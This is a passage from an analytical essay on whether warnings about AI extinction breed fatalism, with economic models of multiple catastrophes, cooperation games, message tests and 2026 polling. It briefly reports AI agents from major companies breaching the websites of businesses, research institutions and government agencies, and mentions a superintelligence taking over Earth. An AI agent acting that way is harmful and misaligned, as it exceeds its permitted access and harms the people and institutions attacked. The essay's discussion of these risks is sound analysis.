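By the same arithmetic, she has a strong reason to work on the larger danger. If p is 50% and q is 10%, removing the AI danger alone raises the chance of survival by 45 points, from 45% to 90%. Removing the climate danger alone adds 5 points. Removing both adds 55, which is 5 more than the separate gains combined, because in 5% of cases both catastrophes would have happened and removing only one wouldn't have helped. If she could do as much about either danger, she should move to AI, and doing so wouldn't be fatalism. Climate campaigners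 also have a reason to want the AI campaigners to succeed, since removing the climate danger would then add 10 points instead of 5.

The calculation would justify giving up altogether only if the AI danger were both very large and impossible to reduce. Few people have good reason to be confident of that, because the probabilities they state can change enormously with the wording of the question.

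The weakest assumption is that a climate catastrophe would be as final as an AI one. Most of the harm expected from climate change, such as heat deaths, floods and failed harvests, falls far short of extinction, and much of it will come sooner. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50% over the century, spread evenly, there is a 93% chance that it won't happen in the next ten years. A flood wall that protects a town ten years from now is therefore worth about 93% of what it would be worth without the AI risk.

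The dangers may not be independent either. A government struggling with floods might regulate AI badly, and a safe and capable AI might help produce clean energy. If the same failures of government would cause both catastrophes, fixing the climate alone would achieve less than the formula implies, but fixing those failures could achieve much more.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

A second danger can have the opposite effect if people live through it. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) studied disasters that make society poorer. They measured the value of averting one as the largest share of its consumption that society would give up to do so.

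In their simplest example, society consumes 1 today and would consume 1 at a later date, but two catastrophes are certain to happen before then unless averted. Each halves consumption, so together they would reduce it to a quarter. Welfare in each period is −1/C, where C is consumption, so a given loss lowers welfare more when people are already poor. If society does nothing, its welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. If it gives up a share w of consumption in both periods to avert one catastrophe, its welfare is −(1 + 2)/(1 − w). That equals −5 when w is 0.40, so society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert one of the two. If there were only one catastrophe, it would give up at most 33%.

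The second danger makes averting the first more valuable because it threatens to leave people poor, when they can least afford another loss. (This requires people to be fairly averse to risk, as economists usually assume.)

However, society would pay 60% to avert both catastrophes, not the 80% you get by adding the separate amounts, because after paying for the first it has less left to spend on the second. Suppose each costs 35% to avert. Welfare is then −4.62 if society averts one and −4.73 if it averts both, so it should avert exactly one, even though either project looks worthwhile by itself.

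This is a reasonable basis for leaving some dangers alone, and it applies to long lists too. In another of their examples, society faces many identical small catastrophes. Averting each one costs 1.5% of consumption and, considered alone, is worth 2%. Society should avert 17 of them and accept the rest. A government that did this would be setting priorities within a budget, and would still spend more than a fifth of society's consumption on prevention.

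Martin and Pindyck also tried the method on seven real dangers, using figures they call rough. The benefit of averting each one alone exceeded the cost, but averting all seven was not the best policy. With moderate risk aversion, the best policy was to avert all but earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With stronger risk aversion, it was to avert the climate catastrophe too, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The choice depends so much on risk aversion because they modelled the climate catastrophe as unlikely but severe, with a 0.4% chance each year of an average 20% loss of consumption. Their results are good evidence that dangers need to be considered together, but they don't reliably show which ones to ignore.

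Accounting for deaths complicates the analysis but does not reverse its conclusion. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) combined economic disasters with pandemics that kill part of the population but leave survivors' consumption unchanged. Each danger increased what society would pay to avert the other, and society would pay more than 10% of annual consumption to avert pandemics.

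They also mention the "dead anyway" effect, which other economists had described earlier. Someone who will probably die soon has little use for her savings, so she may spend more of them on a slightly better chance of living. A patient with a serious illness might sell her house to pay for treatment. But if she thought no treatment would work, she might spend the money on a last holiday instead, so the effect depends on whether people believe they can improve their chances.

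### A high risk and a short future

Many philosophers who write about existential risk care about it mainly because humanity could have a very long future. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this reason becomes weaker, not stronger, if the risk is high. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

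v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose people reduce this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and everything expected after it, so the reduction is worth fr × v/r = fv. This value doesn't depend on r, because a pessimist has a larger risk to reduce but a shorter expected future to protect. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1%.

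In other versions of the model, reducing risk is worth less when the risk is higher. If the work removes a fixed number of percentage points, the gain is a hundred times smaller when the risk is 20% than when it is 0.2%. The gain from a 10% proportional cut shrinks by the same factor, from 50v at a risk of 0.2% to 0.5v at 20%, if the first century is worth v, the second 2v, the third 3v and so on.

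The exception is what Thorstad calls the time of perils, a dangerous period that ends if humanity survives it. If the danger lasts for N centuries and then falls to a low level, the value of reducing this century's risk is approximately

f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × the value of the safe future.

The third factor is the chance of getting through the remaining dangerous centuries. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

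| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, offers a more familiar comparison. Suppose you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but will probably live a long and happy life if you reach Monday. It makes sense to spend a lot on staying alive. If the same daily risk lasts all year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, and it makes more sense to make your remaining days pleasant. This is close to a rational argument for Pinker's "Eat, drink, and be merry".

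Thorstad doubts that humanity's position resembles the weekend. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but he finds little detail in their work about how that would reduce the risk by so much. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas most pessimists blame new technology. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably overcome a few colonists on Mars too.

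People who warn about AI could reply that if a well-made superintelligence helped against the other existential risks, as Bostrom hoped, the dangerous period might end within decades, and humanity's position would be much more like the weekend. *High risk, low reward* mentions the argument that AI could end the time of perils but sets it aside as too complicated for one paper. This is a large gap, because that argument probably matters most to people who think AI is the main danger. They still have to explain why a superintelligence that was safe at first would keep the risk low for thousands of years.

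Thorstad's argument is also about the distant future, and people have other reasons for wanting to prevent extinction. With about eight billion people alive, cutting a 20% risk of extinction by a tenth saves 160 million of them on average, while cutting a 2% risk by a tenth saves 16 million. For anyone who cares mainly about people alive now, the higher risk makes the same proportional reduction ten times as valuable. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk might be justified by its benefits to people alive today. His argument could reasonably change how a philanthropist divides money between helping distant generations and helping poor people today, but it doesn't give a mother who fears for her children a reason to stop trying to prevent extinction.

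### Keeping promises when there may be no next year

Countries and companies often do their part because they want others to do theirs later. Facing several existential dangers at once could weaken that motive by making it less likely that they will all survive until then.

The usual model of cooperation is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two countries decide each year whether to cut emissions. If both do, each gets a payoff of 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cuts, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. In a single year, polluting gives a higher payoff whatever the other country does. But if the game continues, each can promise to cut for as long as the other does and threaten to stop for good if the other cheats.

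Let w be the weight a country gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Permanent cooperation is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, or 3/(1 − w). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later year, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good if

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Suppose a country facing no risk of doom would give next year a weight of 0.95. If the yearly chance of doom is h, the weight falls to 0.95(1 − h), and cheating becomes worthwhile only if h exceeds 47%. Hubinger's figure of a 10% chance of doom within a decade is about 1% a year, which lowers the weight only to 0.94. Even a 90% chance within a decade would lower it only to about 0.75.

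Cooperation is more fragile if a country can cheat for a long time before anyone responds. The table uses the same payoffs with longer rounds.

| Time before the other country can respond | Weight on next round without doom | Chance of doom per round that makes cheating pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.95 | 47% |
| 5 years | 0.77 | 35% |
| 10 years | 0.60 | 16% |

If each round lasts ten years, someone who expects a one in five chance of doom each decade could have a selfish reason to cheat. Pessimism might therefore damage an agreement that nobody can check for many years, but barely affect one with annual inspections. It could also destroy an agreement that was hardly worth keeping to begin with, since a small fall in the weight given to future rounds would be enough.

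The model shows when cooperation can last, but not that it will, because two countries that each expect the other to cheat will both cheat. The only punishment in the model is to stop cooperating. In *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a background paper for the World Bank, Irwin suggests letting cooperators punish cheats without withdrawing their own cooperation, and publicising how many others are cooperating. Someone who reads every week about possible catastrophes but never about the people working to prevent them might underestimate that number.

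A known date for the end of the world would harm cooperation more than a yearly risk would. If both countries were certain of the date, neither could be punished for cheating in the final round, so both would cheat. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so in theory they would never cooperate. Forecasts with dates, such as *AI 2027*, would have this effect only on readers who were certain of them.

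### Games in which everyone can lose

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the players cannot change the chance of doom, but with existential risks, cooperation may prevent the catastrophe. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) modelled this in an experiment in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Members of a group put their own money into a shared fund over several rounds. If the group missed a fixed target, there was a certain probability that they would all lose whatever money they had left. Players could save money by letting others pay, but if too many did so, they would probably all lose it.

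A higher chance of loss raised contributions, as one would expect from the incentives. Suppose each player has €40 and the group needs €20 from each. If everyone pays, each keeps €20. If nobody pays, each keeps an average of €4 when the chance of loss is 90%, and €36 when it is 10%. The group does better by paying only if the chance of loss is above 50%. This result supports the people who publicise dangers, because players who think the risk is small have little reason to pay.

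It doesn't answer Pinker, though, because the players could prevent the loss. The news agency IPS describes another version in which the players had little chance of succeeding, and some paid anyway. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, thought this was probably because the players had been told beforehand about the dangers of climate change. Some people evidently contribute even when the odds are poor, but they could be a small minority.

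Researchers could test the worry about several dangers by adding a second loss that no contribution would prevent. In the €40 game, a 50% chance of such a loss ought to make no difference to a player who cares only about her average winnings. It would halve what she can expect if everyone pays, from €20 to €10, and if nobody does, from €4 to €2, so she would still expect five times as much if everyone pays.

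The answer changes if she can enjoy her money before the second loss arrives. Suppose she has €20 to contribute or spend on dinner tonight, and €40 in savings that she will lose with 90% probability if the group fails. Protecting the savings is worth €36 on average, so if everyone else pays and her share is essential, she should pay too. If an unavoidable danger may take the savings anyway, protecting them is worth €36 multiplied by the chance that it doesn't. Dinner is the better choice if that danger has more than a 44% chance of taking the savings. As before, the other danger has to be large, unavoidable and early to make contributing the worse choice.

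Cooperation can also collapse for a reason unrelated to hopelessness. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 German students play a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If a group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

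When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Half of those 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, but not knowing the exact amount made no significant difference. For another 20 groups, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel chose it after they had paid. Sixteen of those groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a 20% chance of avoiding it, and all four lost.

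The prices explain why. If the threshold is 150 and the nine other players buy 15 chips each, the last player's 15 chips cost her €6 and save her €15. If the threshold is unknown, each chip between the 100th and the 200th lowers the chance of loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to her, so with the €0.05 payment she gets back €0.20 on a €1 chip. The chip is worth €2 to the group, but each player would rather someone else bought it.

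Players who didn't know the threshold still talked as if they took the danger seriously. On average they proposed that their group buy about 166 chips, more than players who knew the threshold. But their groups bought fewer than 80 on average, and most players bought fewer than they had pledged. They were trying to get others to pay, which would make little sense if they thought the loss was inevitable.

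Uncertainty about where the danger begins may be a greater obstacle to cooperation on AI than despair. Nobody knows how capable a system could become before people could no longer control it, so a company that slows down can't be sure that its own restraint will be decisive. More doom scenarios might add more unknown thresholds, while a warning that identified a clear one could help. However, students playing a game for €15 are in a very different position from governments negotiating over AI. The game also ended after a single round of payments, so nobody could punish those who broke their pledges.

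Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing what countries gain by joining an agreement, instead of relying on fear of catastrophe alone. The treaty that protected the ozone layer restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A country that would lose more from these restrictions than it saved by staying out had a reason to join, even if its government doubted that its own cuts would make any difference.

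## What warnings about AI have done to opinion and action

Games and equations can show when people have a reason to cooperate against a danger, but not how they react to being told that AI may kill everyone. A few researchers have tested such messages. In September 2026 the warnings also reached a very large audience, and pollsters surveyed Americans several times within a few weeks.

### Tests of messages about AI

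In October 2025, three organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, tested which messages would move people most. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes their online survey of 1,063 Americans, which covered 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random. On average, each person saw each message about three times, usually alongside different ones.

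Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also scored very well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, followed by inequality and mental health. Existential risk scored lowest overall. It ranked last or second to last with most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

The method forces people to choose, so they can't call every message important, but it produces only a ranking. The researchers had no comparison group that saw no messages, so they couldn't tell whether any of the six themes makes people more likely to act. They wanted to know what would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they recorded only which messages people found compelling. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so even the winning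 theme may not produce many campaigners.

The organisations had a mixed interest in the result. They believe that AI could cause human extinction and want rules to prevent it, so they had no obvious reason to make warnings of extinction look weak. However, the October test supported a strategy that Seismic Foundation already favoured. In July, its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) had reported that people saw AI as making their lives worse in deeply personal ways, and had identified five groups close to taking civic action. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad sentence could change a theme's result a lot. A message from someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and the warnings of extinction might have been more persuasive if they had been better written.

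*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives three reasons why messages about extinction did badly. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find rapid progress in AI unrealistic, and nothing in their own lives resembles an AI takeover. All three would lead people to ignore or dismiss a warning. If they do, most readers never feel the despair that worries Pinker. An online post, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, argues that a story in which everyone dies has nobody to rescue and leaves people feeling powerless, which is much closer to Pinker's concern. This is plausible, but people's choices between messages can't show whether any of them felt powerless.

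Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, got more encouraging results from a pilot study of 100 people. According to *Effective AI Outreach* and a companion version of the post, participants spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But Wilson measured the change by asking participants how their views had changed, and people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher wants.

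### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares at least asked an audience the same questions before and after an event about AI risk. On 11 March 2026, Soares talked for 13 minutes about why advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections as well as drawing out his arguments, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50% to 70%, and the share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

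The change in the median overstates the effect. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%", which the researchers recorded as 50% and 70%. The average rose by only about six points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The share who agreed rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two or three people, but the share who agreed *strongly* rose more, from 73% to 85%.

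Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that a person's first serious encounter with the argument matters more than later ones. If so, another doom scenario may have very little effect on someone who has already read many.

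This audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it was hardly typical of the public. The study also had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from a wish to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers. Forty people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the results overstate the effect.

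Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so someone could answer 95% and still believe a treaty would remove most of the danger. The higher estimates are not a sign of fatalism, and the strong support for making the risk a global priority suggests that most of the audience thought something could be done. The surveys did not cover what people did in the following weeks.

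### Polls before and after the warnings

In July 2023, long before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, about three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, gives the results of a Yahoo News poll from October 2025. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers a POLITICO survey from the weeks after Coxon's post, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers one from the same period by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports another poll.

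| When | Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute/YouGov | AI could eventually threaten human existence | about 75% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo News/YouGov | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | POLITICO/Public First | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
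| October 2026 | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

The table doesn't support SmarterArticles' claim that the September polling proves belief "rose on cue" after the warnings. The 53% and the 63% are answers to different questions, since someone who gives extinction a 10% chance might call it a moderate risk but wouldn't call it likely. In the POLITICO poll, only 37% called the risk significant or thought destruction almost certain, which is close to the 33% who saw a high risk in October. The wording of the question seems to affect the results more than the date does.

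News reports blurred the difference further. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported an answer about risk as an answer about fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) stayed closer to what people had said.

Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. Quinnipiac says the share had already been rising before the March survey. So a summer of alarming news and a month of warnings about extinction seem to have made little difference to this opinion. But people could have become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer, because the question is about daily life.

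Even a clear rise in fear wouldn't have shown that the warnings caused it. The Hugging Face attack had already happened in July, and *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that agents from major companies had also breached the websites of businesses, research institutions and several government agencies. The attacks and the warnings reinforced each other, because an insider's warning is more convincing just after a real attack, and journalists have more reason to cover an attack when insiders are talking about extinction.

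To separate the effect of the incidents from that of Coxon's post, pollsters would have needed to ask the same question before July, between the incidents and the post, and after the post. The polls are also harder to interpret because President Trump called the warnings a hoax in the same weeks and may have persuaded some of his supporters to worry less.

### Who acted

SmarterArticles sums up the public's response to the warnings as "Nothing happened." Its most specific evidence is a march that PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised in London on 28 February 2026. About 300 people walked through King's Cross past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, in what PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. That is a very small crowd for a city of nine million. However, the march took place more than six months before Coxon's post, so it can't show how people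 responded to him. PauseAI's British leader also said that each of its protests had been bigger than the last.

People inside the industry reacted within days. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued for limiting how fast AI systems improve. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed it, and Altman promised to match the first of Anthropic's commitments. OpenAI later cancelled the October release of a new model over safety concerns. These executives had known about the scenarios for years, so they almost certainly did not learn of the danger from a post on X. The incidents may have alarmed them, or the public attention may have made it easier to propose a slowdown that no company wanted to begin alone.

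Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before Coxon posted anything. Earlier warnings may have influenced them, and so may the summer's incidents. The bill, which they formally presented on 23 September, would also pause the development of the most advanced AI, with penalties modelled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work. Common Dreams also quotes Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had rules for AI, including mandatory safeguards.

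At the end of September, major AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews of their work. Trump described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. He still opposed slowing AI down, so the accord is weak evidence that the warnings changed his mind.

A few hundred officials and executives may do more about AI than several hundred thousand marchers could, so the size of protests is a poor measure of total effort. If the warnings helped bring about a lasting slowdown, they would have done more for safety than most of their readers could. But Pinker worries about those readers, and whether they will sustain the effort that democratic politics needs from them over many years.

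Some of the public have become very active about AI, though not about extinction. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, towns across the United States have had to move meetings about data centres outdoors because so many people came. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres.

### Why so few people campaign

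Many people think AI could destroy humanity, but few campaign to stop it. Fatalism would explain this, but so would disbelief, other priorities or the lack of an obvious way to help.

Pollsters could identify fatalism by asking whether anyone can still change the course of AI. The closest question comes from an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults, in which 67% thought AI would have consequences beyond our control, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. But a person can expect AI to have some consequences that nobody controls, as cars did, and still think that good laws would make a great difference.

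Support for regulation suggests that most worried people think something can still be done about the risk. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Since those shares add up to 159%, at least 59% of Americans must have given both answers, which is at least four in five of those who were concerned. Someone who believed nothing could help might still say yes to a pollster, since answering takes little effort, but would have no particular reason to.

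People can think the government could control AI and still feel powerless themselves. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *The Terminator*, told the Los Angeles Times, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". People in Seismic's research similarly described AI as something that happens to them. Not believing that they can make a difference could stop people from acting as surely as fatalism would. Theusch seems to have lacked that belief, but he didn't say that catastrophe was coming whatever anyone did.

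Many people may also doubt the warnings. Only about half of those in the POLITICO poll said the AI leaders who issued them genuinely believed them, and in the Quinnipiac poll 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. Experts are also divided. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which 43% thought catastrophic risks from AI were generally overstated, although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. People who hear experts disagree may think the danger is possible but not feel sure enough to spend their free time working on it.

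SmarterArticles treats people's continued use of chatbots as a sign of shallow belief. In the Yahoo poll, 85% of those who had used a chatbot found it at least somewhat helpful. Continued use is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a sincere believer could keep asking a chatbot to write emails when one person stopping would reduce the risk of extinction by practically nothing.

There is better evidence that people give AI risk a low priority. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Climate change came up in 58% of the answers, nuclear and similar weapons in 42% and pandemics in 37%, but AI in only 9%. When YouGov included AI in a list of possible causes the year before, about 17% chose it. So some people seem to find the danger plausible when reminded but don't think of it by themselves.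 These surveys came two years before Coxon's post, which may have changed what comes to mind.

Seismic found in 2025 that people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The trend is unclear because accounts of Seismic's data differ. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites Seismic as finding that concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60%, while the post that reported the ranking cites Seismic for a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. The two figures may come from different questions, and neither can show what effect the warnings had.

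People also tend to see AI as a greater danger to society than to themselves. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report that 48.6% of Americans thought AI would be highly risky for society, but only 24.1% thought it would be highly risky for them personally. Extinction would kill everyone, so many of those who saw a high risk only for society must have had other harms in mind.

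The crowded meetings about data centres are a strong reason to think that people also lack a way to act on fears of superintelligence. A resident who objects to a data centre knows where it will stand, when the council will vote and whom to complain to, while someone who fears a superintelligence knows none of these things. In the AP-NORC poll from the end of September, 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, and Pointer reports that the bills before Congress were unlikely to advance soon because members had left for the election campaign. But the residents may care much more about their electricity bills than about extinction, so a clear way to act may not be the only difference.

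The public wants more moderate measures than much of the campaigning calls for. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Americans thought their country needed AI to compete, and hoped it would lead to medical discoveries. Many people who would support slower development may not want to join a group that demands a ban.

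The polls are better explained by people giving AI risk low priority and feeling personally powerless than by a widespread belief that humanity is doomed. They can't rule out that the warnings made some people fatalistic, because the pollsters didn't ask the same people about their hopes before and after they heard the warnings.

### Violence

The petrol bomb attack on Altman's home in April 2026 raised the opposite worry, that warnings could drive a few people to violence. Jordyn Abrams makes this case in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). Abrams writes that the suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. After the attack, he allegedly tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters, and he had written a manifesto that listed AI executives to kill.

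Abrams argues that people who think the end is near will tolerate more risk and feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Islamic State used visions of the apocalypse in this way. Abrams also points to the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. The survey by Billet and colleagues gives this idea some support, since people who thought the end was near were more willing to back extreme action, such as martial law. But backing martial law in a questionnaire doesn't show that someone would throw a petrol bomb.

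If more than half of Americans see at least a moderate risk of extinction from AI, well over 100 million adults hold the kind of belief that Abrams fears. Hardly any of them have attacked anybody, so the belief is a very poor predictor of violence. But if a message reaches 100 million people and moves one in ten million of them to violence, there will be ten attackers, and no experiment of ordinary size could detect an effect that rare.

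The cases also don't show how much the rhetoric contributed. A man who is ready to kill may look for a cause that justifies it, and without the warnings about AI he might have found another. Ted Kaczynski, whom Abrams mentions as an inspiration to anti-technology extremists, began sending bombs in the 1970s, long before today's warnings.

Abrams doesn't want companies to hide the dangers, but asks for language "based on facts and not fear". Most advocates would agree. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends that people begin with shared values, speak plainly, stay grounded in reality and keep the conversation constructive. But a plain statement can be terrifying. Hubinger gave his odds of extinction calmly and called them his personal view, and it is hard to see how he could have put the same belief more mildly.

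Countering fatalism could make violence slightly more likely. A fatalist has no reason to attack an executive because she thinks it would change nothing, but she has more reason to do something drastic if she becomes convinced that catastrophe is close and that individuals can prevent it. Advocates can reduce this danger by condemning attacks quickly, as PauseAI did, and by describing lawful action that might work. Lawful action would also help against despair if people believed in it.

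### Warnings as advertising

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that talk of extinction helps to sell AI, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation sounds as if it could easily handle tasks like answering emails. He points out that after Musk and others called for a pause in March 2023, investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been considering share sales that could value them at a trillion dollars.

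Coxon insisted that the fears were "not a marketing stunt". Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but replies that a warning can be sincere, and even correct, and still work as an advertisement. Evidence of Coxon's honesty therefore doesn't count against Serazio's argument, which makes it harder to dismiss than the cruder accusation of hype.

The first part of the argument has a little experimental support. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing harm. That doesn't establish that the headlines make anyone more likely to buy AI. The investment that followed the 2023 letter also followed the success of ChatGPT, and investors could see how many people were using it.

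Serazio's own research suggests that AI companies don't rely on fear in their paid advertising. He studied more than seventy recent commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials advertise help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If fear attracted customers, one would expect at least some of the commercials to hint at it. Investors may respond differently from customers, but OpenAI postponed its sale of shares in 2026, which one would not expect after a successful month of publicity.

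The warnings have not made the AI industry popular with voters. In an October poll by ABC News and its partners, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society. If many of them vote for strict regulation, looking powerful will have badly hurt the companies.

Similarly, a president who believes that AI could overpower humanity may decide that his country must have it first. Marcus thinks the warnings sped AI up in this way. In the CBS poll, most people wanted AI to slow down but also thought America must develop it faster than China. Campaigners who stress AI's power without proposing an agreement that includes China may therefore strengthen the case for racing.

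Trump is the obvious example, but he only partly fits the theory. When a reporter asked him on 11 September whether he was concerned about extinction, he said he wasn't, and that he worried about what would happen if America didn't win. He clearly thinks AI is powerful. But he rejected the warnings and had commercial and military reasons to want the lead, so he might have said the same if nobody had mentioned extinction.
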